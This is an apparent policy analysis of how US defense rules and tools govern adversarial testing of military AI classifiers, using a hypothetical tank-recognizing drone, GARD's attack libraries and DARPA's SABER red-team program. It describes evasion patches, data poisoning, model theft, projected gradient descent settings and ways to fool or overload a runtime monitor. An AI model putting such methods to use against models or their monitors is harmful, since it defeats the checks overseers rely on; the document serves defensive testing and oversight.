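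The summary also defines "adversarial AI" as AI that targets other AI systems. A tester who took this definition literally could leave out attacks that use no AI, such as copying a pattern from a manual onto a tank or inflating a decoy.

In the operational framework, testers "should create adversarial examples and use other robustness training techniques". This combines testing a model with training it, and the training can make the test less informative. If testers give the developers 500 images of patched tanks to train on, a good score on the same 500 images shows mainly that the model has learned them. The guidebook warns elsewhere that test data too similar to the training data can make an evaluation worthless for other conditions. By the same reasoning, a red team has to keep some of its patch designs from the developers.

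The framework on human-systems integration covers 13 topics, from usability to training. None is adversarial attack, but an enemy could exploit two of them, workload and trust. Decoys can overwhelm an operator even when the operator recognizes each one, since dismissing fifty at ten seconds each takes more than eight minutes. An operator who has seen a classifier get 95% of vehicles right will probably trust it too much when a new adversarial patch lowers that figure to 60%. CDAO wants testers to measure trust "across operational conditions", which would reveal this excessive trust only if the conditions included an attack.

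### The two developmental test guidebooks

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives a reason for adversarial testing that would hold even without an enemy: a learned model can fail at scattered points among conditions in which it normally works. Conventional test planning, called design of experiments, can miss these failures because testers choose a limited set of conditions and estimate the results in between. This suits an artillery shell, whose behavior changes smoothly except in well-understood places, such as near the speed of sound. But testers who photograph a patched tank at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 meters might see the classifier succeed every time, although the patch hides the tank between 1,150 and 1,250 meters.

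The test office concludes that average and worst-case performance will typically need separate tests, and that finding the worst case "requires sequential red-teaming techniques". In a sequential test, the team uses each result to choose the next trial. For example, if the classifier's score for "tank" drops slightly at 1,000 meters, the team tries 1,050 and 1,100, and keeps following the drop until the classifier no longer recognizes the tank.

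Here, "requires" describes what the work involves rather than imposing an obligation. The other wording is weaker. Search-based adversarial methods "may be useful" for finding inputs on which the model is undependable, and "may be needed" to find its deficiencies efficiently. In the advice on test plans, adversarial testing is one of five approaches that "could be incorporated". The others include combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of conditions, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or malformed inputs.

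The guidebook is clearer about robustness than the Responsible AI documents are. The test office explains that some specialists use the word to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean worst-case performance that is still acceptable. From a mission perspective, the office calls a system robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. Testers can use this definition once someone has decided what performance is unacceptable.

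The AI guidebook has no main section on attacks. The test office also left AI-specific cyber risks to version 3.0 of its cyber testing guidebook, which was still forthcoming in February 2025. As a result, the AI guidebook names model theft as a danger but leaves much of the advice on it to the later guidebook.

The Department of Defense's 180-page autonomy guidebook covers adversarial testing in a section of about two pages under test strategy. A section of similar length covers exploitable vulnerabilities. Automated searches for outliers come under test planning, and runtime assurance, which monitors a system as it operates, comes under test execution. Placing adversarial testing under strategy is sensible because a program has to budget for a red team long before the team starts work.

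According to its scope note, the guidebook "is not a directive" and leaves out organizational roles, so it does not make anyone responsible for the adversarial test. It also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover headquarters software that searches drone video and recommends targets. Such software probably falls outside Directive 3000.09 too, but the AI guidebook covers it.

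### One drone program from test plan to report

The hypothetical drone that recognizes tanks, trucks and ambulances now needs a test plan. Its lead tester has worked on artillery for 15 years and has never trained a model, so she works from the AI guidebook. Italics mark each point where she has to choose a threat model, attack strength or stopping rule that the guidebook's planning advice does not specify.

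The drone's contract may limit how much access the tester's red team can have. The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that default contract language on "data" may not include training data, and that the language on "software" may not include the model. If the contract has these gaps, the red team will receive only the finished drone, which limits the kinds of enemy it can imitate. The test office urges programs to settle data rights early. The tester still has to decide how much access the red team should have.

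For the test strategy, the guidebook recommends a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key, which matches each coming decision with the test data that officials need for it. A tester could list the share of tanks with adversarial patches that the system misses beside the decision to begin operational testing, and officials would then notice if the figure was missing. To define that test, she first has to decide which enemy to assume, such as troops with paint, a laboratory with a copy of the model, or someone who corrupted the training data two years earlier. The guidebook lists threat projections among the analyses that inform a program's early decisions, but a projection limited to enemy missiles and jammers would not help her choose.

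The test office's guidebook gives good advice on performance measures. It describes an imaginary chemical detector whose developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks. They produce a detector with so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The guidebook therefore tells testers to find out what developers are trying to maximize and compare it with what commanders need.

For the drone, the usual measures include recall, the share of real tanks that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of vehicles it calls tanks that really are tanks. The F1 score combines them:

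F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 95% recall and 80% precision has the same F1 score, 0.87, as one with 80% recall and 95% precision. But one in five vehicles that the first classifier labels as tanks is something else, possibly an ambulance, compared with one in 20 for the second. The guidebook warns that a generic balanced score will almost never be the right target for training. It also gives testers a role in setting minimum performance levels, but they have to ask for a separate minimum for vehicles with adversarial patches.

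The checklist for training data includes whether the data are "free from data poisoning" but gives no procedure for finding out. The guidebook recommends data cards, which record where the data came from and how developers processed them, so a tester can at least look for suppliers that nobody has checked. To inspect the data directly, she must decide how small a poisoning attack the test should be able to catch. If an attacker has altered 50 of 100,000 images and she inspects 1,000 at random, there is about a 60% chance that her sample contains none of the altered images, and she may not recognize one even if it is there.

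A perturbation test compares the model's answers for ordinary images with its answers for slightly altered copies. "Slightly" has no fixed size, so the tester decides how large the changes should be and whether to make them at random or let an attacker choose them. In a hypothetical test, the label might change in 2% of images when each pixel shifts at random by up to 1%, in 8% when the random shift is up to 5%, and in 70% when an attacker chooses the direction of shifts of up to 5%. A report could present any of these three figures as a robustness result.

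Automated tools can run the sequential search for a patch, but they all require an accredited simulation, meaning one that officials have approved for this specific use. The guidebook's summary of the operational framework describes simulation as "not yet ready for mission-informed testing" of AI. Testers can search in simulation for promising patches, then print the best ones and put them on real vehicles. This can confirm that a patch works outdoors, but it will miss patches that work outdoors and look harmless in the simulation.

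She must also decide when to stop searching. If each new design independently has a 1% chance of working, a team has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works after 100 tries and a 95% chance after 300. At ten designs a day, those searches would take 10 and 30 days. A good team should do better because it learns from its failures, but nobody knows in advance how likely a design is to work. Two programs could both report that their red teams found nothing, even though one team searched three times as long.

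The guidebook describes runtime assurance as a common way to limit the damage when a model is brittle. A decision module checks each input and the model's answer. If the input looks unlike the training data, or if a very small change would alter the answer, the module switches to a simpler, more dependable model. Testers need to verify that the module detects bad answers in time, that the switch works, and that the backup model can perform the task.

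An enemy can attack the monitor as well as the classifier. One patch might fool the classifier while looking ordinary to the monitor. Another might make the monitor reject every image, so that the system has to rely on its backup. If the classifier finds 95% of tanks and the backup finds 70%, the second patch hides another 25 of every 100 tanks without fooling the classifier. The checks on the backup would show how well it performs, but the tester also has to decide whether her attackers know about the monitor. The National Academies committee's idea of planting a backdoor to see whether a monitor reacts would be useful here, provided that the team also tries attacks designed to avoid detection.

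During integration, developers test the model first in a digital simulation of the drone, then in a mix of simulation and real hardware, then in prototypes. If they find a fault late, they may have to go back and retrain the model. The test office acknowledges that repeating tests will conflict with the desire to move on to designing the rest of the system. After each retraining, the tester decides which attacks to run again, under schedule pressure to run only a few.

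Officials hold a readiness review before operational testing. The guidebook advises programs to expect questions about unexplained behavior and about any large change in performance that followed a small change in test conditions, such as a drone failing to detect a tank once a patch is added. The guidebook does not set a miss rate at which the drone should fail the review.

The tester could write that the classifier "underwent adversarial testing and performed acceptably", or that a team with a copy of the model worked for 30 days and its best patch hid tanks in 45% of trials between 500 and 1,500 meters. The second version follows the test office's general advice in the guidebook, which is to tell operators and decision makers concisely where a model fails. But no reporting format in the planning advice requires her to include the team's access, time or best result.

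The Department of Defense guidebook describes the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as mandatory for all AI-enabled programs, but the directive itself would exempt a drone whose operator approves each target. A tester who relied on the guidebook could wrongly assume that senior officials would review such a drone and catch a weak adversarial test.

CDAO's operational framework recommends performance thresholds that trigger intervention once a system is in service. Each program sets its own thresholds, so it must decide how large a drop in performance should restart adversarial testing. To notice a drop, the program also needs to know about the targets the system missed. For a drone that detects tanks, a log of detections would not include the tanks it missed.

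### How much to leave to the tester

There are good reasons for flexible guidance. The department uses machine learning in electronic warfare, navigation and translation as well as in cameras, and a limit on the size of a printed adversarial patch would not apply to a radio receiver. The test office describes measures for learned models as an area of active research and expects to revise its advice. It also warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with development, since teams often train several models before they find one that works. An experienced red team would probably do better with this freedom than with a list of attacks from 2025.

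Many testers, however, do not have such a team. Before the guidebooks appeared, Smith and colleagues described the evaluation of a model's vulnerabilities as a gap in test practice, and the lack of procedures as a significant source of risk in high-consequence uses. The guidebooks narrow the gap by naming methods and explaining why average scores mislead. But most of the decisions still open in the drone program are the ones an artillery specialist is least prepared to make. The test office lists training for test teams among the new resources that programs will need.

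Testers who lack the expertise will naturally turn to the people who built the model. The Department of Defense guidebook says the data scientists who prepare the training data will be "heavily involved in, if not solely responsible for" testing those data, and it asks government testers to consult them closely. This is a sensible way to find mislabelled images, since nobody knows the data better, but it is a risky way to find poisoned ones, because the person who introduced them could be among those checking. Flexible guidance can therefore unintentionally move a decision from the government to the contractor.

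The argument that systems vary too much for specific guidance is strongest for measures and attack strength, which depend on the kind of sensor and model. It is much weaker for the threat model and the stopping rule, because any weapons program can consider whether an enemy could capture the system and how many days the red team should get. The test office could advise programs to assume that the enemy has a copy of the model and suggest a minimum period for the red team's search, without specifying any adversarial patches. A program with unusual circumstances could depart from these defaults and record its reasons, which is close to how "should" already works in the department's binding issuances.

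## Mandatory rules for operational and cyber testing

The developmental guidebooks leave most decisions about adversarial testing to each program. Binding rules appear at the next stage, operational testing, and DOT&E issued most of them on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Instruction 5000.98, replaced the operational and live-fire parts of the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023). DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* lists five related manuals, on survivability and lethality, test plans, simulation, software, and AI.

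The AI manual is numbered 5000.101, although the instruction refers to it as 5000.97. It applies to weapons bought through any acquisition route, including the middle tier, and to highly classified programs. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the hypothetical drone's vehicle classifier but not a language model that suggests where to search. The general rules on operational and live-fire testing still apply to the whole drone.

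### Duties related to attack

The table combines the relevant duties from the AI manual and the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024).

| Who acts | What they do about attack | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Live-fire test organizations | Include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction" in tests | Must |
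| Live-fire test organizations | Consider how an enemy could reach the model through its data, its software or its sensors | Must |
| Operational and live-fire testers | Plan for conditions that push the system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning | Must |
| Operational and live-fire testers | Track the model's performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks" | May |
| Program manager | Give testers access to training data and the model's technical specifications | Must |
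| Program manager | Have a strategy for input data that could harm the model's behavior in use | Must |
| The program's joint test team | Include AI experts, and look for weak or missing requirements on survivability and lethality | Must |
| Operational and live-fire testers | Report how far an enemy can reduce the weapon's effect on its targets | Must |

The requirement to include evasion in testing is the most specific rule on adversarial attack in the Pentagon documents discussed so far. It falls under live-fire testing, which DOT&E now defines to include cyber and electronic threats as well as physical ones, so a program with an AI-enabled weapon cannot comply by testing only against physical threats.

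The manual does not specify how strong the evasion attack must be, how long testers should search for one or what score the weapon must reach. Its required metrics include accuracy, precision and recall, and each program decides which others to add. It mentions robustness against adversarial inputs only as an example of what testers might evaluate.

Some of the definitions are also poor. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes ordinary data analysis better than the theft of a model. It doesn't define "counter-AI techniques". An experienced red team would understand what DOT&E meant, but a reluctant program could use the glossary to argue for an easier test.

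The rules on access are more helpful. The developmental guidebook only warned that standard contracts might not give the government the model or its training data. Under the AI manual, the program manager must make sure testers have the training data, and test organizations help write contracts that give them the trained parameters. With those parameters, a red team can mount a white-box attack.

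Testers must also withhold some of their data from the developers. These independent test sets must contain examples unlike the training data and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". Testers could include new adversarial patches in these sets, but the manual does not specifically require it. A set containing only snow, dust and faulty sensor readings would arguably comply.

The joint test team's duty to look for missing requirements could matter even more, because the team could find that a requirements document does not mention adversarial attack. The team must report such gaps, and the program manager must use the findings when writing contracts. However, the team works on survivability and lethality requirements in general, so it will find this gap only if it thinks of attacks on the model.

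### How cyber testing works

Before testing a weapon's cyber defenses, the joint test team carries out a mission-based risk assessment. The team identifies the functions a mission depends on, works out how an enemy could disrupt them, and describes attack scenarios to test. For the drone, one scenario might be an intruder using a maintenance laptop to replace the vehicle classifier with a faulty copy. The team must update the assessment at each acquisition decision and as threats change.

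Cyber testing has two main phases, which the 2024 manual calls the "cooperative test" and the "adversarial test". DOT&E's older guidance called them the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment and the adversarial assessment.

In a cooperative test, testers work openly with the program. They scan the drone and its support equipment for known weaknesses, including at least those in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws. They then try to exploit what they find. The manual lists three starting positions for the attacker: no access, physical and virtual access, or virtual access only. Testers must try each one that applies. In the drone program, they might start with a network password or a captured drone.

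The adversarial test is closer to combat than the cooperative test. A certified red team attacks while a trained unit uses the drone on a mission and cyber defenders try to detect and stop the attack. The red team can use weaknesses found in the cooperative test or look for new ones. Testers measure whether the red team got in, how the attack affects the mission, and how long the unit takes to recover.

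For every cyber attempt, successful or not, testers must report the time spent at the keyboard, the tools used, the level of access gained and the result. The same rule would be useful for tests of adversarial patches, because it would show how long the team searched for an effective patch.

Cyber testing also has binding rules at the developmental stage. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March on Manual 5000.103, which sets policy and procedures for that stage across all department systems. Developmental testing of AI still depends on an advisory guidebook. A program can therefore face firmer rules for testing its network than for testing its classifier while the classifier is easiest to change.

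### Does a painted tank count?

Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on a tank and a drone's classifier no longer recognizes it. Nobody has touched the drone, sent it a signal or stolen a password. Whether the mandatory tests cover this attack depends on several definitions.

A pattern painted on a tank to fool a weapon's classifier is probably not a cyberattack under the Department of Defense survivability manual. The manual defines a cyberspace attack as actions taken *in* cyberspace, which includes computer networks and embedded processors. Someone could argue that the pattern qualifies because the classifier runs on an embedded processor. But the enemy acts on the tank, and the rest of the cyber procedure fits the pattern badly. The pattern has no network address or access level to report, and the vulnerability database would not normally list a particular classifier's weakness to a particular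 design. A cyber team could therefore complete the whole procedure without testing a painted pattern.

The rules on electronic threats are not much better suited. The manual's definition of the electromagnetic spectrum covers all frequencies, including visible light, but an electromagnetic attack involves using energy or certain weapons against a target. Shining a laser into the drone's camera would qualify, but it would be a stretch to include paint that reflects sunlight.

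The painted tank nevertheless falls within live-fire testing, for two reasons. First, the AI manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, for example to make it produce inaccurate results, which does not require a network intrusion. The same part of the manual mentions "sensing capabilities" as something an enemy can attack. Second, the survivability manual requires lethality tests to examine how enemy countermeasures affect a weapon, and the test report must cover the enemy's "signature management", which means controlling how a target appears to sensors. A program therefore could not properly omit painted vehicles on the grounds that they were not a cyber threat.

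A program could still choose an easy pattern to test. It could claim to have met the duties to test against countermeasures and attempted evasion by using an ordinary camouflage net and an old adversarial patch designed for another classifier, without trying any pattern designed for its own drone. The risk assessment might prevent this if the joint test team described an enemy who had captured a drone, since the obvious next step would be to test patterns that enemy could paint.

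Lethality tests provide one useful measure, the number of weapons needed to achieve the desired effect. Suppose the drone destroys 80% of the tanks its classifier recognizes. If the classifier recognizes 95% of ordinary tanks, each drone has a 76% chance of success, and a commander needs two drones for at least a 90% chance of destroying one tank. If a pattern cuts recognition to 40%, the chance per drone falls to 32% and the commander needs six. This calculation assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently, but all six carry the same classifier and see the same pattern, so sending more may help much less.

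The lethality rules less clearly cover a pattern that makes an ambulance look like a tank, because the pattern does not protect a target. Those rules require an evaluation of collateral damage, but the term usually means harm caused while striking a real target, not choosing the wrong one. The AI manual's rule on evasion is a better basis for testing such a pattern. Testers must also evaluate how often an AI-enabled system performs unintended tasks, which should include selecting an ambulance as a target.

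The rules are much more precise about jamming. Testers must report the ratio of jamming power to signal power and how long the jamming takes to take effect. For a painted pattern, comparable figures might be the distances at which it works, the share of tanks it hides and the time the red team spent designing it. The manuals don't specifically require these figures, but the survivability manual directs testers to identify the conditions under which a system can still operate, which gives a conscientious team a reason to report the figures.

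Separate cyber and live-fire tests could also miss a combined attack. An intruder might steal the classifier from a contractor's network and give it to someone who designs patterns to fool it. If the cyber team demonstrated the theft while another team tested an old pattern, neither would learn what an enemy could do with the stolen model. The manual requires planners to consider coordinated attacks where applicable. To test this one, the cyber team would have to give its copy of the classifier to the team that paints the patterns for the live-fire test.

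### Who can reject a weak test

The services' operational test agencies are independent of the programs they test and report directly to their service chiefs. The independence of live-fire organizations is less protected, because the instruction defines them as groups that the program manager identifies. The manager of the drone program therefore has a say in who carries out the mandatory evasion test.

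DOT&E is a strong check on the programs it oversees. Operational or live-fire testing cannot begin until DOT&E approves the test plan, which it should normally receive at least 30 days in advance. It must agree to later changes, and a test that loses required data remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. DOT&E could therefore refuse a plan that used only an outdated patch. It can also approve exceptions to the AI manual.

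The official who decides on production can approve a weapon despite bad test results. For programs under oversight, DOT&E sends an independent report to that official, the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff and the congressional defense committees, and the official must weigh its findings. The instruction also requires program managers to record deficiencies and to allow time and money for correcting them. These rules make it harder to ignore a failed evasion test, but they do not set a failure rate at which production must stop.

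Federal law requires operational and live-fire testing for major programs, so the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those tests. But the list of attacks on AI appears only in a manual, so the board might let a program omit the evasion attack from its live-fire test.

The rules also cover testing after fielding, when an enemy may introduce new patterns. Program managers must work with testers to set criteria for another evaluation, such as the passage of time or a major change in the environment. The instruction calls for more frequent follow-on tests of AI-enabled systems and of systems facing rapidly changing threats. Follow-on testing generally does not apply to urgent or middle-tier programs. A middle-tier weapon that goes straight into service must instead undergo a demonstration planned like a full initial operational test.

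### AI coding tools and the Tailoring Guide

The September 2026 instruction on AI coding tools, "Accelerated Mission Software", requires tools used on proprietary software to meet security requirements from the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. MeriTalk reports that suppliers must also let designated officials audit and monitor the tools' use.

These conditions apply to the tools that help write software, not to every model inside a weapon. Suppose a developer uses an AI assistant to write the code that sends camera images to the drone's classifier. The assistant would need approval, and a person would have to review any change to safety-critical functions. Neither step would show whether the classifier recognizes a painted tank, but the review could catch a flaw that let an intruder replace the classifier.

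Another part of the instruction may apply more broadly, and could cover a weapon's classifier if the weapon's software comes under the instruction. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that military organizations must determine the risks of each "AI-enabled capability", check before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor them in use. As Harper describes it, this requirement does not set a benchmark for performance under attack, so a program could use accuracy on ordinary images as its benchmark.

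The Tailoring Guide might also apply to weapons through cybersecurity approval. Program managers must already give cyber test results to the officials who authorize a system to operate, and those officials could apply the guide to a model inside a weapon. The September instruction's condition on coding tools does not require them to.

### What Congress has added

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI, covering threats such as model tampering, model extraction and prompt injection. Section 1513 ordered a framework of security standards for AI suppliers, which must address risks such as data poisoning, and required a progress report to Congress by the same date. Neither section requires any particular weapon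 to pass an adversarial test.

Section 1061, which concerns autonomous weapons more directly, requires the department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. Congress can then ask how the department tested a weapon that did not go through the usual senior review, although the notice does not replace that review.

The testing provisions in the Senate bill that NOTUS described would go further, but they won't bind any program unless Congress passes the bill and the president signs it. If enacted, they would be harder to remove than the duties in the DOT&E manuals, which the department can rewrite on its own.

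## DARPA's GARD program and the test tools that came from it

DOT&E's AI manual requires live-fire testers to include evasion attacks but sets no method for carrying them out. Testers can get some of the software they need from Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA (2019) announced GARD as a search for a new generation of defenses, because existing ones protected only against attacks their designers had anticipated. The test tools were meant to show whether the new defenses worked.

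DARPA's call for bids, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set three aims: a theory of why learned models are vulnerable, defenses against whole categories of attack, and a testbed for trying those defenses in realistic scenarios. DARPA planned 48 months of work, starting in about December 2019. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams, according to Intel (2020). Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the test tools and training material. To keep the results objective, DARPA barred any company that won a contract for defenses from also building the testbed.

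GARD covered attackers who had a full copy of the model, attackers who could only query it, and "blind" attackers who had neither a copy nor query access. DARPA also wanted at least one test in the physical world in each of the program's three phases. But it excluded military systems and datasets because GARD was basic research, and it limited the teams to already published attacks. Anyone who uses GARD's tools to test a weapon therefore has to supply the military images and decide what the enemy can do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related program would address the military more specifically.

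### What the program released

DARPA put the tools online in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, compared this openness to that of cryptography, where letting people attack a technology has helped to improve it. Enemies can also download the attacks, but most of the attacks were already in published research.

| Product | What it is | Possible use for a vehicle classifier |
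|---|---|---|
| Armory | A platform that runs defenses against known attacks in scenarios that users can change | Repeating an identical test after each retraining |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | A software library of attacks and defenses, covering evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference about the training data | Producing the attacked images |
| APRICOT | A dataset for research on physical patches that fool models which locate objects | Trying a defense on patches before making new ones |
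| Google Research Self-Study | "Test dummies", which are common kinds of defense with known faults | Teaching testers to find out why a defense fails |

IBM's ART library existed before GARD, and GARD's researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it. Armory relies heavily on ART for its attacks, so running both tools does not give a tester two independent results.

### A test from model to score

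Suppose a tester wants to know how small, deliberate changes to images affect the hypothetical drone's classifier. A test with a library such as ART follows the steps below, though the figures are invented.

1. **Model.** The tester connects the classifier to the library through a short piece of code that passes images in and answers out. For a white-box attack, the code also has to return the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error.
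2. **Data.** She loads 1,000 labelled images of tanks that the developers have never seen. The classifier recognizes 95% of them before any attack.
3. **Attack.** She chooses projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method. The software moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Whenever a pixel strays too far from its original value, the software pulls it back to the limit.
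4. **Strength.** Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. She sets a limit of 8, a step of 2 and 40 repetitions. Four steps would be enough to reach the limit, but the extra ones let the attack change direction when its first attempt fails.
5. **Defense.** She runs the attack on the original classifier and then on one with a defense, such as adversarial training.
6. **Metric.** The original classifier recognizes 40% of the attacked tanks and the defended one recognizes 70%.

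A model that draws boxes around vehicles needs a different metric, because it can label a tank correctly but draw the box in the wrong place. For such models, IBM lists mean average precision, which compares the predicted boxes with the correct ones. In a patch attack, the software changes only the pixels inside a chosen area.

The tester should also repeat the test at several attack strengths. Accuracy might fall from 95% with no attack to 71% at a limit of 4, 40% at 8 and 6% at 16. If accuracy were still 60% when the attacker could change every pixel completely, the attack was probably faulty, since such an attacker could replace the tank with a picture of a truck.

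Some defenses cause this kind of false success. For example, a defense that rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The report would show a nearly perfect defense. An attacker who knew about the rounding could design the attack using a smooth approximation of it, and might then succeed easily. The test dummies exist because, as DARPA noted, researchers often believe that a defense works broadly until a slightly different attack breaks it.

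### GARD's own measures and targets

DARPA used two formulas to score defenses. N is accuracy without an attack or a defense, P is accuracy under attack with no defense, M is accuracy under attack with the new defense, and B is accuracy under attack with an existing defense:

Defense Figure of Merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

The first formula gives the share of lost accuracy that the defense recovers. In the drone example, that share is (70 − 40) / (95 − 40), or about 0.55. If an existing defense would have reached 60%, the second formula gives (70 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 1.5, so the new defense recovers one and a half times as much accuracy as the existing one.

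For images, DARPA wanted the first score to exceed 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 in the three phases, and the second to exceed 1.3, 2 and 3. The drone's defense would have met the targets for the first phase and missed those for the second. For sound and video, the final target for the second score was 100. A defense can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so even a perfect one could reach 100 only if the existing defense recovered 1% or less.

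The scores also depend on the attack. Suppose the tester stops the attack after one step, and the original classifier still recognizes 85% of tanks while the defended one recognizes 94%. The first formula gives (94 − 85) / (95 − 85), or 0.9, for a defense that scored 0.55 against the stronger attack. Neither formula counts accuracy that the defense loses on unattacked images, so a drop from 95% to 90% on those images would not affect the result. DARPA planned to judge the scores alongside other measures, including computing time and the attacker's access.

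These numbers were goals, and neither the 2021 announcement nor DARPA's program page, *GARD*, reports whether any defense reached them. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, later called the program's defenses "state-of-the-art" but gave no scores, and even the best available defense can still fail against most attacks.

### From a research library to CDAO's test software

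Turek made that remark on 27 March 2024, when he also announced that "some of those tools and capabilities" had gone to CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) did not date the handover or list what it included. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and requested nothing for 2025 because the program was ending.

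A February 2024 CDAO briefing listed the two main test tools, ART and Armory, as existing open-source tools, next to software from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC is CDAO's project to develop shared software for testing AI models. According to *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, one of the project's contractors, JATIC addresses the problem that defense programs had been building their own test tools, with little guarantee that these would work together.

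IBM adapted ART for JATIC under the name Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes a curated selection of ART's methods, with guides, records of how each assessment was done, and an application for people who write little code. Despite the word "Hardened" in its name, the software does not make a model robust. The artillery specialist who had to plan the drone's test from a guidebook would probably find HEART easier to use than the full library, though she would still have to choose the attack and its strength.

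HEART also follows a common set of programming rules called MAITE, which lets different JATIC tools use the same models and data. For example, Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit simulates realistic changes in images by modelling the sensor. A tester could run it and HEART on the same 1,000 images of tanks and compare how much a blurred lens and an enemy attack each degrade the model's performance. If the tester reports both results, it is harder to pass off a test of natural failures as a test against attack.

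There is much less evidence that weapons programs use the software. Its PyPI download page, *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, advertises support for defense uses, and IBM's *DoD Tutorial* works through a drone example with an invented user. DefenseScoop's account of the handover does not name any program that had used GARD's tools. Testers may have used them on classified weapons, but the download page and tutorial cannot establish that.

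### Why DARPA started SABER

In March 2025, a year after the handover, DARPA opened a new program on the same threat. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited bids to help build an AI red team for operational testing. According to the document, the department has established procedures for operational cyber tests but no comparable ones for attacks on AI. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown".

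DARPA identified a gap between laboratory and battlefield conditions. Researchers usually give the attacker a copy of the model and full control of its input. In war, the attacker has to obtain the model or work without it, then deliver the attack through a moving sensor in whatever light and weather there is. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well the attacks would work in practice.

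That is a reasonable description of one attack tried in both places, but the laboratory figure is not an upper bound on what an enemy could do. An enemy might design a better patch, or corrupt the training data when the laboratory tested only patches. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and that an attacker could also target the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links.

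SABER consists of two nine-month exercises, each with four one-week experiments. In one exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The red team starts with existing tools to establish a baseline, then uses new ones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none.

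The rules allow the red team to steal a model's parameters through a cyberattack and use them to design an adversarial patch. Separate cyber and live-fire tests could miss this combination. The team may not take over the vehicle's steering directly, because that would bypass the AI.

DARPA measures the red team's success with a formula:

AI Red Team Effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

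P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and each θ is a weight that reflects the operational setting. The goal is to raise the baseline score by 10%, then 20%, then 40% over each exercise.

Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometers per hour, so P is 0.8. If T and C are both 0.5 and each weight is one third, the score is about 1.67. The red team could raise the score by about 40% by halving time and cost, even if the attack slowed the vehicle no further. The score makes sense as a measure of a red team, since a cheap, quick attack is more useful to an enemy. It would be a poor pass mark for the vehicle, so a tester would need to report P separately.

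Public news of SABER since its launch has mostly concerned contracts. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and BidPulsar (2026) lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May for work on physical-world attacks. These announcements describe planned work, not exercise results. The Lockheed contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If the whole program also started in February 2026 and kept to DARPA's schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise would last from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027.

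Outsiders may learn little even after the exercises end. GARD published its tools for anyone to use, but SABER is classified up to Secret, and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER's scope also excludes improving the vehicles' defenses, although DARPA expects the red team to share feedback with the teams that supply them.

### What an available tool adds to a requirement

A contract could now define "robust against adversarial attack" in terms an auditor can check. It could require the drone's classifier to recognize at least 70% of 1,000 unseen tanks under projected gradient descent, with a perturbation limit of 8, a step size of 2 and 40 iterations. The contractor would have to hand over the settings and results, and the government could rerun the test. With such a clause in place, the contractor could not easily object that no usable test existed. The software seems most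 valuable for repeat testing, since the test would be cheap enough to run after every retraining.

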